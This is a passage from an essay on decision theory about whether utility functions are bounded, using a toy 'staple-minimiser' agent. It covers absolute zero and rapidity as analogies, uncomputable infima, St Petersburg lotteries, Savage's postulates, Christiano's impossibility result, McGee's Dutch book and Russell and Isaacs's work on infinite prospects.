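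### Absolute zero

Physicists use limits that no object reaches, so physical scales are a natural test of the description view. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, compared two ways of assigning numbers to temperatures. He started with the air thermometer, on which equal degrees correspond to equal expansions of air at constant pressure. Air heated from water's freezing point to its boiling point expands by 0.366 of its initial volume. If it kept shrinking at the same rate below the freezing point, its volume would reach zero at −100/0.366, or about −273 degrees.

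Thomson proposed a different scale based on the work that a perfect engine can produce. On this scale, the engine produces the same amount of work when a fixed quantity of heat passes from a body at T degrees to one at T − 1, whatever T is. The same heat passing through one degree on the air thermometer produces more work at low temperatures than at high ones, so each air-thermometer degree spans more degrees of the new scale as the temperature falls. Thomson noted that "infinite cold" is at −273 on the air thermometer but corresponds to no finite temperature on his own scale.

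In modern thermodynamics, the work available per degree is inversely proportional to the temperature above absolute zero, so Thomson's 1848 scale is in effect logarithmic. If it agrees with the air thermometer at 0 and 100, Thomson's number drops by about 738 degrees each time the distance above −273 shrinks to a tenth. For the same bodies, the air-thermometer readings approach a finite limit while Thomson's numbers fall without end.

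Physicists generally accept that no process can cool a body to absolute zero in finitely many steps, but they had a good estimate of where that limit was long before anyone could get near it. Thomson calculated it from the behaviour of warmer air by imagining air with no volume, much as we calculate the staple-minimiser's infimum from the utilities of ordinary piles. A defender of the description view might reply that "air with no volume" describes something at the limit. But air turns to liquid well above −273 degrees, so no sample of air ever fits that description.

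### The speed of light

A body with mass can get as close as one likes to the speed of light but cannot reach it. Physicists also describe motion by rapidity, which is half the natural logarithm of (1 + v)/(1 − v), where v is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Rapidity increases with speed but has no upper limit.

| Speed as a fraction of the speed of light | Rapidity |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.47 |
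| 0.99 | 2.65 |
| 0.999 | 3.80 |
| 0.9999 | 4.95 |

Rapidity is useful because it adds up in a way that speed does not. Suppose a spaceship leaves Earth at 0.9 of the speed of light and fires a probe straight ahead at 0.9 relative to the ship. Relative to Earth, the probe travels at (0.9 + 0.9)/(1 + 0.81), or about 0.994. Its rapidity is about 2.94, twice the ship's.

Motion therefore has a finite limit if we measure it by speed but not if we measure it by rapidity. On either scale, there is no fastest body with mass. Here we can describe something at the limit, namely light, and if we include light in what we measure, rapidity can no longer give everything a finite number. But the limit for bodies with mass does not depend on anything travelling at that speed. In relativity, the limit follows from how measurements of space and time are related, and it would be the same in a universe with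 no light.

### Where the analogy with utility breaks down

These physical limits come from laws about what can happen. For example, accelerating a body takes more and more energy as it approaches the speed of light. No such law makes it hard to produce outcomes with utilities near the infimum. Adding the thousandth staple to a pile is no harder than adding the first, but it matters less to the agent with utility 1/(n + 1).

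A physicist can use both speed and rapidity for the same body, converting between them as needed. An ordinal theorist can likewise switch between 1/(n + 1) and −n, but someone comparing lotteries by expected utility cannot.

Temperature and utility also have different kinds of zero. *Terminology suggestion*, another LessWrong post, recommends saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils", since "utils" sounds like an amount of something that one can add up or double. The zero of a utility scale is as arbitrary as the zero of an everyday thermometer, but temperature also has an absolute zero, as the post acknowledges.

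An agent whose utility has a finite infimum has something similar to absolute zero, because the ratio between two outcomes' distances above the infimum is the same on every utility scale that fits its choices between lotteries. If the utility of n staples is 1/(n + 1), zero staples is twice as far above the infimum as one staple. But the infimum depends on which outcomes we include, whereas absolute zero would not change if we discovered a new substance. If we add an infinite pile with a utility of −1, the distances become 2 and 1.5, and the ratio falls to 4/3.

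### Adding an outcome at the limit

Someone who dislikes a limit that no outcome reaches could add an outcome there. For the staple-minimiser, the obvious candidate is an infinite pile, ranked below every finite one. The agent then has a worst outcome, which seems to be what the description view requires.

As before, the ranking does not determine how far the infinite pile lies below the finite ones. If one staple has utility 0 and no staples has utility 1, the bounded staple-minimiser's utilities for finite piles approach −1, but the infinite pile might have a utility of −3. To get rid of its one staple, the agent would then accept a 40% risk of any finite pile, however large. But it would refuse a 40% risk of the infinite pile, because that gamble's expected utility is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6, or −0.6.

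To put the infinite pile exactly at the limit, we need a further condition, such as that an agent who accepts a given risk of every finite pile must not refuse the same risk of the infinite pile. The infinite pile's utility must then be −1. If it were −1 − d, with d > 0, the agent would refuse any risk of the infinite pile above 1/(2 + d). But the agent accepts every finite pile at risks up to 1/2, so it would violate the condition at any risk between 1/(2 + d) and 1/2.

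Reasonable agents could reject this condition. A prisoner who will live forever, for example, might find each extra century of a sentence less bad than the one before, so that the badness of finite sentences approaches a limit. The prisoner might still regard an endless sentence as far worse than that limit, because it has no release date to look forward to. The endless sentence is a new kind of outcome, and the prisoner's attitude to long finite sentences does not settle how bad it is.

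Even when the condition holds, adding the infinite pile does not change the agent's choices between lotteries over finite piles only. Those choices already determine the limit of −1, so the bound is meaningful even if no one has described an outcome with that utility.

An outcome at the bottom of the scale does not guarantee the usual kind of bound, either. Later in the same discussion, Chantiel considered an agent that minds each extra year of torture as much as the one before. Chantiel proposed giving eternal torture a satisfaction of 0 and n years of torture a satisfaction of 1 − nε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. Every satisfaction then lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome at 0 can be described.

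But suppose this agent must choose between one year of torture for certain and a gamble that gives n years with probability p and none otherwise. The certain year has a satisfaction of 1 − ε and the gamble has an expected satisfaction of 1 − pnε, so the agent refuses the gamble whenever pn is greater than 1. However small the risk, the agent refuses if the torture would last long enough, just as it would if n years of torture had a utility of −n. It also won't accept any ordinary positive risk of eternal torture to avoid a finite period of torture. Chantiel intended this, but it violates Continuity. So this agent has no positive risk threshold even though its worst outcome can be described, whereas the bounded staple-minimiser has a threshold of 1/2 without any worst outcome.

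### Finite descriptions

Chantiel and conchis both discuss situations that someone can describe or imagine. Here, an outcome is describable if some finite text in a fixed language picks out that outcome and no other. The language needs exact rules because ordinary English allows contradictions. For example, "the smallest whole number not describable in under fifteen English words" has only eleven words, yet it seems to describe a number that by definition needs at least fifteen.

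There are only countably many describable outcomes. If the language has 100 characters, there are 100 texts with one character, 10,000 with two, a million with three and so on. We can list the texts in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, so every text eventually appears. Each text describes at most one outcome, so this also lists the describable outcomes.

Fishburn's theorem then guarantees that any complete and transitive ranking of the describable outcomes has a utility function. Even the lexicographic ranking of bundles of two goods has one if we keep only the describable bundles.

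Leaving out outcomes that cannot be described can change the infimum. Suppose a staple can last for any positive length of time. Most of these durations have no description, because there are uncountably many durations but only countably many descriptions. This makes no difference for an agent that simply prefers longer durations and whose utility changes smoothly, because there is a describable fraction of a second below any positive duration. But an agent could have a strange preference and regard all the indescribable durations as much worse than the describable ones. The infimum over the describable outcomes alone would then be too high.

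### A limit that no algorithm can compute

When utility is 1/(n + 1), the infimum is 0, although nobody can describe a finite pile with that utility because there isn't one. For some agents, no algorithm can calculate the infimum, even though each outcome has a simple description and a utility that anyone can calculate. These agents are a problem for a weaker view that a defender of the description view might adopt, which is that we must at least be able to calculate the infimum. The construction uses a Specker sequence, named after the mathematician Ernst Specker, who published the first one in 1949.

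All computer programs can be listed and numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some eventually halt and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Running a program can show that it halts, but a program that is still running after a billion steps might halt later or run forever.

For each number n, run the first n programs for n steps each. Let s(n) be the decimal whose kth digit after the point is 1 if program k is among them and has halted, and 0 otherwise. Now give a staple-minimiser the utility function

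u(n) = 1/(n + 1) − s(n).

Calculating u(n) takes a finite number of steps, and the result is always a fraction. As n grows, 1/(n + 1) falls, while s(n) never falls because a program that has halted stays halted. So u(n) falls with every extra staple, and this agent ranks piles in the same order as every other staple-minimiser.

Suppose program 2 halts after 5 steps, program 1 halts after 40, and no other program among the first 40 halts within 40 steps.

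| Staples, n | s(n) | u(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.157 |
| 39 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 0.11 | −0.086 |

The utility drops by about 0.1 between 39 and 40 staples because program 1 halts at that point. Someone who had calculated the first 39 utilities might have expected them to level off just below 0.

The agent's utility is bounded below by −1/9, because s(n) is never more than 0.111..., or 1/9. As n grows, 1/(n + 1) approaches 0 and s(n) approaches a number s, whose kth digit is 1 exactly when program k eventually halts. The infimum of u(n) is therefore −s. No pile has this utility, since one more staple always lowers u(n).

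If an algorithm could compute the infimum to any accuracy we ask for, we could use it to find the first k digits of s. We would compute s to within a tenth of a unit in the kth decimal place and round to k places. Rounding gives the right digits because the later digits of s, all 0 or 1, add up to at most a ninth of that unit. From the kth digit, we could determine whether program k ever halts. Since this would work for every k, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether every program halts, no algorithm can compute the infimum to every accuracy.

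We can still calculate u(n) for larger and larger piles and get closer to the infimum, but we have no general way to tell how close we are. For the agent with utility 1/(n + 1), a pile of 1000 is enough to get within 0.001 of the infimum, and there is a similar rule for any other accuracy. For the new agent, no algorithm can take the desired accuracy and return a large enough pile, because calculating that pile's utility would give us the infimum to that accuracy.

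The infimum can still be described. The number s has a finite definition in which its kth digit is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it does not. More generally, anyone who can describe a bounded utility function can describe its infimum as the infimum of that function. An infimum that nobody could describe would therefore have to belong to a utility function that nobody could describe as a whole, even if each outcome and its utility could be described individually. If the description view requires only that the number can be described, every bounded agent that a theorist can specify meets the requirement.

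Some constructive mathematicians accept a real number only if there is a method for calculating it. They could deny that −s exists, in which case the agent's utilities have no greatest lower bound, just as the positive fractions whose squares exceed 2 have none among the fractions. But they would still agree that −1/9 is a lower bound, because a short calculation proves it. So the agent's utility is bounded even on this strict form of the description view.

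The agent can compare any two simple lotteries whose probabilities are fractions by calculating both expected utilities exactly and picking the higher. The uncomputable number matters only when we ask about all piles at once. Suppose that program 1 does not halt on its first step, and that the agent can either keep one staple or accept a 47% risk of a larger pile, with no staples otherwise. The agent will accept that risk for every pile if program 1 never halts, but will refuse it for some pile if program 1 eventually halts.

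## Lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only simple lotteries, but some gambles that are easy to describe have infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and gives the staple-minimiser one staple for each toss. The agent receives n staples with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every positive whole number n. Its choices between simple lotteries do not determine how it ranks this one, even if we extend all four axioms to infinite lotteries.

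To see why, take the staple-minimiser with utility 2/(n + 1) − 1, for which one staple has utility 0. The expected utility of the one-per-toss lottery is about −0.23. Imagine another agent with the same utilities that also gives some lotteries a bonus, equal to the limit of 2ⁿ times the probability of n staples as n grows. The bonus is 0 for a simple lottery, because large piles have probability 0. For the one-per-toss lottery, the product is 1 for every n, so the bonus is 1.

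Suppose the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility plus bonus, and considers only lotteries for which the products approach some number. Mixing two lotteries averages both their expected utilities and their bonuses, so the agent satisfies all four axioms, like an expected-utility maximiser. It also ranks simple lotteries exactly by expected utility. But it values the one-per-toss lottery at about 0.77, and so prefers it to one staple, even though the lottery always gives at least one staple and gives two or more half the time.

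To exclude agents like this, a theorist needs a further principle linking a lottery to its outcomes. For example, a lottery whose outcomes are all no better than x should be no better than x. Principles of this kind lead to contradictions when utility is unbounded, but not when it is bounded.

### The St Petersburg lottery turned downward

For convenience, we move the zero of the staple-minimiser's unbounded utility function so that k staples have utility −k. Suppose the agent receives 2ⁿ staples if the coin first lands heads on toss n.

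| First heads on toss | Probability | Staples | Contribution to expected utility | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | −1 | −4 |

Each row adds −1, so the totals fall without limit and the lottery has no finite expected utility. Call this lottery S. It is the St Petersburg lottery with losses in place of prizes. In the original, the prize is 2ⁿ dollars. Lin, an imagined agent in Russell and Isaacs (2020), *Infinite Prospects*, values each dollar equally and considers the original lottery better than any finite amount of money.

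We can still compare S with simple lotteries by truncating it. Let S(k) be the same lottery, except that the agent receives nothing if the first k tosses are all tails. S(k) has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of −k. S gives the same result as S(k) if heads comes up within the first k tosses and a worse result otherwise, so S is worse than S(k). This holds for every k, so S is worse than any finite pile of staples, even though it always produces a finite pile.

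This breaks Continuity. The agent prefers no staples to one staple, and one staple to S. Continuity therefore requires some probability p such that a gamble with a chance p of S, and otherwise no staples, is as good as one staple. If p is 0, the gamble guarantees no staples, which is better than one staple. If p is positive, we can choose a k greater than 1/p (for example, 1001 if p is one in a thousand) and replace S with S(k). The new gamble's expected utility is −pk, which is below −1, so it is worse than one staple. S is worse than S(k), so by Independence the original gamble is worse still. Therefore no value of p makes the agent indifferent.

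By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-billion risk of S is worse than a guaranteed pile of any finite number of staples. An outcome with a utility of minus infinity has a similar effect, but here every outcome has a finite utility.

The bounded staple-minimiser does not have this problem. With utility 2/(n + 1) − 1, S has an expected utility of about −0.53, slightly worse than three staples for certain.

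Making the agent less sensitive to large piles does not help unless its utility becomes bounded. If n staples have utility −log₂(n), then S has an expected utility of −2. But if we increase the piles from 2ⁿ to 2^(2ⁿ), their utilities are again −2, −4, −8 and so on, and the sum again has no finite value. This construction works for any unbounded utility function, because there is always an outcome extreme enough to make up for its low probability. Karl Menger used a version with gains instead of losses in 1934.

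When utility is unbounded in both directions, a lottery may have no expected utility, not even an infinite one. Suppose an agent's utility equals its net holdings of staples, and a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads is on toss n, the agent gains 2ⁿ staples when n is odd and owes 2ⁿ when n is even. The successive outcomes contribute +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on to the expected utility, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and does not converge.

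In another lottery, the Pasadena game, the amounts 2ⁿ/n are alternately won and lost, so the contributions are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Their sum approaches about 0.69 in this order, but about 0.35 if we take two losses after each gain, and other orders can give any total. A lottery specifies only outcomes and their probabilities, so there is no reason to prefer one order. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane cite a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which guarantees that at least one coherent price exists for such gambles but in general gives only an interval of them.

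### How Savage's postulates force utility to be bounded

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) assumes less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because it does not take probabilities as given. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain its terms with a horse race. A state specifies which horse wins, a consequence is what the agent gets, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. For example, a bet on Horse A is an act that gives $100 if A wins and nothing if B or C wins. If an agent's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's seven postulates, we can derive the agent's probabilities for events and utilities for consequences from those preferences.

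Savage did not set out to limit utility. According to Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Fishburn and Savage discovered only later that the postulates imply a bound. Savage acknowledged it in a footnote to the 1972 edition, and Kenneth Arrow found the same result for a similar system. The proof relies mainly on these requirements:

- The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all acts, and every way of assigning consequences to states counts as an act.
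- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, the agent's preference between them depends only on the other states. This is the sure-thing principle.
- The agent can divide the states into events as unlikely as it likes, which is a result of the sixth postulate.
- If an act is no better than any consequence that a second act could have, it is no better than the second act. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better", and when we consider only the states in some event. This is the seventh postulate.

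Suppose a staple-minimiser with utility −n satisfies all of these. Since every assignment of consequences counts as an act, S is an act, and the agent must rank it. If the first k tosses are tails, every possible result of S is worse than having no staples, so by the seventh postulate S is no better than having no staples in those states. In all other states, S gives the same result as S(k). S is therefore no better than S(k) for any k, which makes it worse than every finite pile.

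Now let T be the same as S, except that the agent receives no staples instead of two if the first toss is heads. T is better than S in that case and the same otherwise, so the agent prefers T to S. But T is also worse than every finite pile, by the same argument. It is therefore worse than every possible result of S, so the seventh postulate implies that T is no better than S, which contradicts the agent's preference for T.

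A theorist could avoid the contradiction by dropping the seventh postulate, but the remaining postulates would place too few limits on preferences between acts with infinitely many consequences. An agent could satisfy them all and still prefer the one-per-toss lottery to one staple because of a bonus.

The other candidate is the requirement to rank all acts. Wakker thinks this requirement is the flaw in Savage's system, and supports this view with a theorem in which utility can be unbounded while Savage's other postulates still hold. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, also traces the bound to the combination of infinitely many events that the agent does not treat as impossible and the rule that every assignment of consequences is an act. Cassese calls complete preferences over so many acts "hardly plausible" as an account of behaviour, and quotes Robert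 Aumann's description of completeness as perhaps the most questionable axiom.

Even in the coin example, there are uncountably many ways to assign piles of staples to tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on. Only countably many have a finite description, so Savage requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could ever offer it. This is a good reason to doubt that real agents have complete preferences. But S takes one sentence to describe, so this reason does not justify having no preferences about S.

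### Christiano's impossibility result

The computer scientist Paul Christiano has shown that a contradiction arises even without a complete or transitive ranking, and without assuming that the agent has a utility function. He assumes three conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- **Antisymmetry:** the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded Utilities:** there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, compared with some fixed starting point.
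- **Dominance:** take two lists of lotteries, and suppose each lottery on the first list is worse than the corresponding one on the second. Then mixing the first list is worse than mixing the second with the same probabilities, even if the lists are infinite.

One outcome is "more than twice as good" as another, relative to a starting point, if the agent prefers a gamble with equal chances of the better outcome and the starting point to getting the lesser outcome for certain.

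The proof also works for outcomes that get worse. Let the starting point be no staples, and let the piles contain 1, 3, 9, 27, ... staples. For a staple-minimiser with utility −n, an even chance of three staples or none is worse than one staple for certain, an even chance of nine or none is worse than three for certain, and so on. Let L be a lottery that gives no staples with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. The table shows two ways to describe L.

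| Probability | L as a mixture of certain results | L as a mixture of coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | no staples | none or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | none or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | none or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | none or 27 |

In the last column, the overall chance of one staple is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of three is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and the later piles also have the right probabilities. The chance of no staples is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., which is 1/2. So both columns describe L. But in every row the coin toss is worse than the certain result, so Dominance implies that L is worse than itself, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

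If outcomes are unbounded in both directions, a weaker form of Dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture be better than a fixed outcome if every lottery in the mixture is better than that outcome, and worse if every lottery is worse. Suppose an agent's utility is its net holdings, and a lottery gives it a gain of 1, a debt of 3, a gain of 9, a debt of 27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair each gain with the debt after it, every pair is worse than holding nothing, since 1/2 − 3/4 and 9/8 − 27/16 are both negative, so the lottery is worse than nothing. But if we set the first gain aside and pair each debt with the gain after it, every part is better than nothing, so the lottery is also better than nothing.

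Christiano thinks unbounded utility is the easiest condition to reject, but he doubts that an agent can simply choose to reject it if it describes how the agent feels about extreme outcomes. He originally suggested that someone committed to unbounded utility should stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, but he later became more sympathetic to giving up Dominance.

### McGee's Dutch book

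A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Vann McGee argued in 1999 that anyone with unbounded utility is vulnerable to one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version for an agent that values every dollar equally. Someone offers the agent an infinite series of bets on how many tosses a coin will take to land tails.

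| Bet | Agent loses | Agent gains | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if first tails is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if first tails is on toss 2 | $21 if first tails is on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if first tails is on toss 3 | $45 if first tails is on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

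In each bet after the first, the gain is half as likely as the loss but more than twice as large, so every bet is favourable. Suppose the agent takes them all. If tails first comes on toss 1, the agent gains $3 on bet 1 and loses $4 on bet 2. If tails first comes on toss 2, it gains $9 and loses $10. The agent loses exactly $1 overall whatever happens, even if the coin never lands tails.

The expected values add up to $2, yet the bets together are worth −$1. An agent that takes only the first k bets has a small chance of collecting the last and largest gain without paying the loss on the next bet. This happens if tails first comes up on toss k. For k = 4, the gain is $45 and the probability is 1/16. As k grows, this gain gets larger and less likely, and it keeps the expected value of the k bets just below $2. If the agent takes every bet, no bet is the last, so any gain comes with the loss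 on the next bet.

Bounded utility blocks the series. Each prize must be worth more than twice the loss it compensates for, and the next loss must be larger than that prize, so eventually no prize is good enough. The argument does not depend on money, and *Trust in Bayes* restates it for an agent whose utility is unbounded in human lives or in proofs of theorems.

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that the loss shows any irrationality. They compare the agent to Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but not if she takes finitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she is expelled. So with infinitely many choices, it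 can be a mistake to pick the option in each that is best regardless of the others.

If the agent decides on all of McGee's bets at once, it should therefore take finitely many, such as the first hundred. No number is best, since adding one more bet always raises the expected value. If the bets are offered one at a time, and the agent's present choice doesn't influence its later ones, accepting each bet is reasonable. The agent then loses a dollar because it cannot commit itself in advance, but Arntzenius and colleagues do not count this as a failure of rationality. They would rather accept this loss than rule out unbounded utility, since some preferences that require it seem perfectly coherent.

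### Keeping utility unbounded

An agent can keep unbounded utility by leaving S out of its ranking. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives axioms for preferences over a limited collection of lotteries. Any mixture of two lotteries in the collection must also be in it. An agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it ranks the collection by expected utility and every lottery in it has a finite expected utility. The collection can include infinite lotteries even when utility is unbounded. For the staple-minimiser with utility −n, it can include the one-per-toss lottery, which has an expected utility of −2.

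Christiano's proof does not apply to such a collection, because it mixes infinitely many lotteries at once, and a collection can allow mixtures of two lotteries without allowing infinite mixtures. But the agent then has no guidance about S or about any gamble with some chance of yielding S. Christiano thinks that realistic agents should give some positive probability to facing a St Petersburg lottery. If they do, all their options fall outside the collection. Others reply that enormous outcomes may be so improbable that expected utilities stay finite. But this requires probabilities to fall fast enough relative to the agent's utilities, and the agent's evidence about the world does not guarantee that they will.

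A theorist who restricts the lotteries also has to say which ones are allowed. In 1970, Morris DeGroot allowed those with finite expected utility. Wakker objects that this uses the agent's utility function to state a condition that is supposed to be about preferences, so nobody could test it directly. He proposes a condition called truncation-continuity. Truncating a lottery from below means picking an outcome and replacing everything worse with it. Truncation-continuity requires that if a lottery is worse than some simple lottery, at least one of its truncations from below is also worse than that simple lottery. A matching condition applies to truncations from above.

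Suppose the staple-minimiser with utility −n especially dislikes lotteries with no maximum number of staples, and considers the one-per-toss lottery as bad as five staples. It then prefers three staples to the lottery. But every truncation of the lottery from below has an expected utility above −2, and so is better than three staples. Truncation-continuity therefore rules this agent out, while Cassese's more general theory allows it. In that theory, the value of an act is its expected utility plus a "bubble", a term that is zero whenever the act's utilities are bounded. Here the bubble is −3.

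Wakker also requires each act to be exactly as good as some act with finitely many consequences, which excludes S. Together with versions of Savage's other postulates, these conditions guarantee that the agent maximises expected utility, even if its utility is unbounded. They allow normal distributions over utilities, which have no highest or lowest value and which statisticians use constantly. Wakker's theorem does not cover acts with infinite or undefined expected utility, which he leaves to future research, so it gives an agent who is offered S no more help than Fishburn's axioms do. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes a different revision, which weakens Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility.

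Another approach keeps S but lets the agent have no preference between some acts. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) follows Savage but drops what it calls the "too strong hypothesis" of a complete ordering. Wakker finds several gaps in the model, including how to treat utility that is unbounded in both directions and how to keep preferences transitive. He suggests it would be better to compare two acts by the expected *difference* between them. If one act gives s staples and the other gives s + 1, where s is the result of S, the difference is always one staple. The agent can then prefer the first, although neither act has a finite expected utility.

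This method often gives no answer. For example, a lottery X could use one more coin toss, giving 2s staples for heads and two staples for tails. X then gives two staples with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8 and so on, exactly like S. But the expected difference between X and S is undefined, because X is infinitely worse on average if the coin lands heads and infinitely better if it lands tails. So the agent neither prefers one lottery to the other nor considers them equally good, even though both give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

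Declaring S and X equally good would make matters worse. Let Y be like X with heads and tails reversed, so that Y also has the same probabilities as S. Suppose the agent is due to receive s staples twice. If it regards S, X and Y as equally good, it should be willing to exchange one lot for X and the other for Y. One of these gives 2s staples and the other gives two, so whatever the coins do, the agent receives 2s + 2 staples instead of 2s. Russell and Isaacs mention a general result by Seidenfeld and colleagues that, given a few modest assumptions, unbounded utility conflicts with the idea that only the probabilities of outcomes matter.

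Finally, an agent can rank every lottery but give up Dominance. The simplest way is to treat all lotteries like S as equally bad. But then the agent does not care whether the risk of S is 1% or 99%, or whether someone adds a thousand staples to every possible result. A more careful agent might still prefer one act to another whenever the first gives a better result in every state, and reject Dominance only for infinite mixtures of lotteries. Lin is such an agent, and Russell and Isaacs argue that she faces problems too.

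### Russell and Isaacs on infinite prospects

Lin cannot put a price on a St Petersburg ticket because it is worth more than any finite amount of money. But the ticket always pays a finite amount, so any sure outcome worth more than every finite amount is also worth more than the ticket. No sure outcome could therefore be exactly as good as the ticket, even if we add imaginary outcomes with infinite or hyperreal values. Likewise, for the staple-minimiser, S is worse than every finite pile but better than any sure outcome that is worse than every finite pile, so new kinds of number cannot provide a utility for S.

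The next part of the story shows that Lin will choose badly. Lin owns ticket A. Someone across town offers her $100 plus ticket B in exchange for A. Ticket B has the same probabilities but depends on a different coin. The return trip costs $50. Lin prefers B plus $50 to A, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite amount, including $116, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever B had paid. She ends up with A and $50 less than if she had stayed at home.

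Lin might foresee this and stay at home, but she still loses money in a variation of the case. The other person will visit her, tell her what A has paid, and offer her B in exchange for A plus $100. Lin knows that she will accept once she hears the result, whatever it is. At present she would rather lose $50 than make that swap, so she pays $50 to prevent the visit. She would have been better off letting the visitor in and refusing to trade.

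Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or countable number of events, each with positive probability. If an agent considers one option at least as good as another given each event, the agent should consider that option at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better given some event. Lin prefers A given any particular result for B and prefers B given any particular result for A, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

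Savage's sure-thing principle is in effect the same principle restricted to finitely many events. A main argument for it is that agents who violate it choose plans that are sure to turn out worse than others they could have chosen, or pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that someone who accepts this argument in finite cases should also accept it in infinite ones, because it is quite ordinary to learn the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers.

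The reply by Arntzenius and colleagues to McGee does not transfer easily to Lin. Eve has no best option, because whatever finite number of pieces she takes, one more would be better, so it is hard to blame her for choosing an option that another one beats. But none of Lin's other plans is sure to turn out better than staying at home with A. Arntzenius and colleagues also argue that an agent may be reasonable at each moment and still lose because it cannot control its later choices. Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence has nothing to do with infinity, so if it excuses Lin, it equally excuses people who violate Savage's principle in finite cases. Someone who already rejects the argument against those people has no reason to accept it against Lin, so Lin's story is mainly a problem for people who accept ordinary expected utility theory and want to keep unbounded utility.

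When the probabilities are given, the corresponding principle for lotteries is Countable Independence, which extends Independence to infinite mixtures and is close to Christiano's Dominance. It rules out any lottery that is worse than all its own outcomes. S is a mixture of its possible piles, and also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. If S were worse than every pile, Countable Independence would imply that S is worse than itself.

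An agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function satisfies both principles, but Russell and Isaacs point out that some agents without real-valued utility satisfy them too. They imagine Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers whichever lottery gives her the higher chance of the aquarium, however small the difference, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. She violates Continuity, so no real-valued utility function represents her preferences between lotteries, but she still satisfies Countable Independence.

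The principle requires a condition called Limitedness, which forbids any endless series of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the last, or at least twice as bad, compared with a fixed starting point. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) represents preferences of this kind by possibly infinite sequences of real numbers. Each number is bounded, and the agent compares two sequences by the first place where they differ.

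A staple-minimiser could regard an infinite pile as so bad that it always chooses the lottery with the lowest chance of one, and break ties with the utility function 2/(n + 1) − 1, where n is the number of staples. It would satisfy Countable Independence but would refuse even the smallest risk of an infinite pile to get rid of one staple. If it broke ties with 1 − n instead, it would violate Limitedness, because piles of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... staples would each be twice as bad as the last, compared with no staples. Chantiel's agent violates Limitedness for the same reason, since it considers every extra year of torture equally bad, although all its scores lie between 0 and 1. If an agent also satisfies Continuity, it has a real-valued utility function, and Limitedness then requires that function to be bounded above and below.

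## What a limit on badness commits an agent to

Bounded utility avoids the contradictions that infinite lotteries produce, but an agent whose utility has a lower bound must treat some terrible things as almost negligible. Suppose an agent cares only about how many years of torture it will suffer, and that t years have a utility of 2^(−t/50). Zero years have a utility of 1, and each additional 50 years halves the utility, which approaches 0 but never reaches it.

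| Years of torture already faced | Utility | Cost of 50 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 |
| 1000 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000048 |

For the agent, the 50 years of torture after the first thousand add about a millionth as much badness as the first 50. Suppose the agent will suffer 1000 years of torture if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. It would rather suffer another 50 years if the coin lands heads than 20 minutes if it lands tails.

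Some bounded functions level off more slowly. With a utility of 1/(1 + t/50), the 50 years after the first thousand still lower utility by about 1/230 as much as the first 50 do. But under every bounded function, the loss from each further 50 years eventually becomes tiny. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the losses from successive 50-year periods cannot total more than 1, so at most a thousand periods can each lower utility by 0.001 or more. After the last of these, every further 50 years lowers it by less than 0.001. The same reasoning applies to any smaller positive amount.

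### Chantiel and conchis on fifty more years

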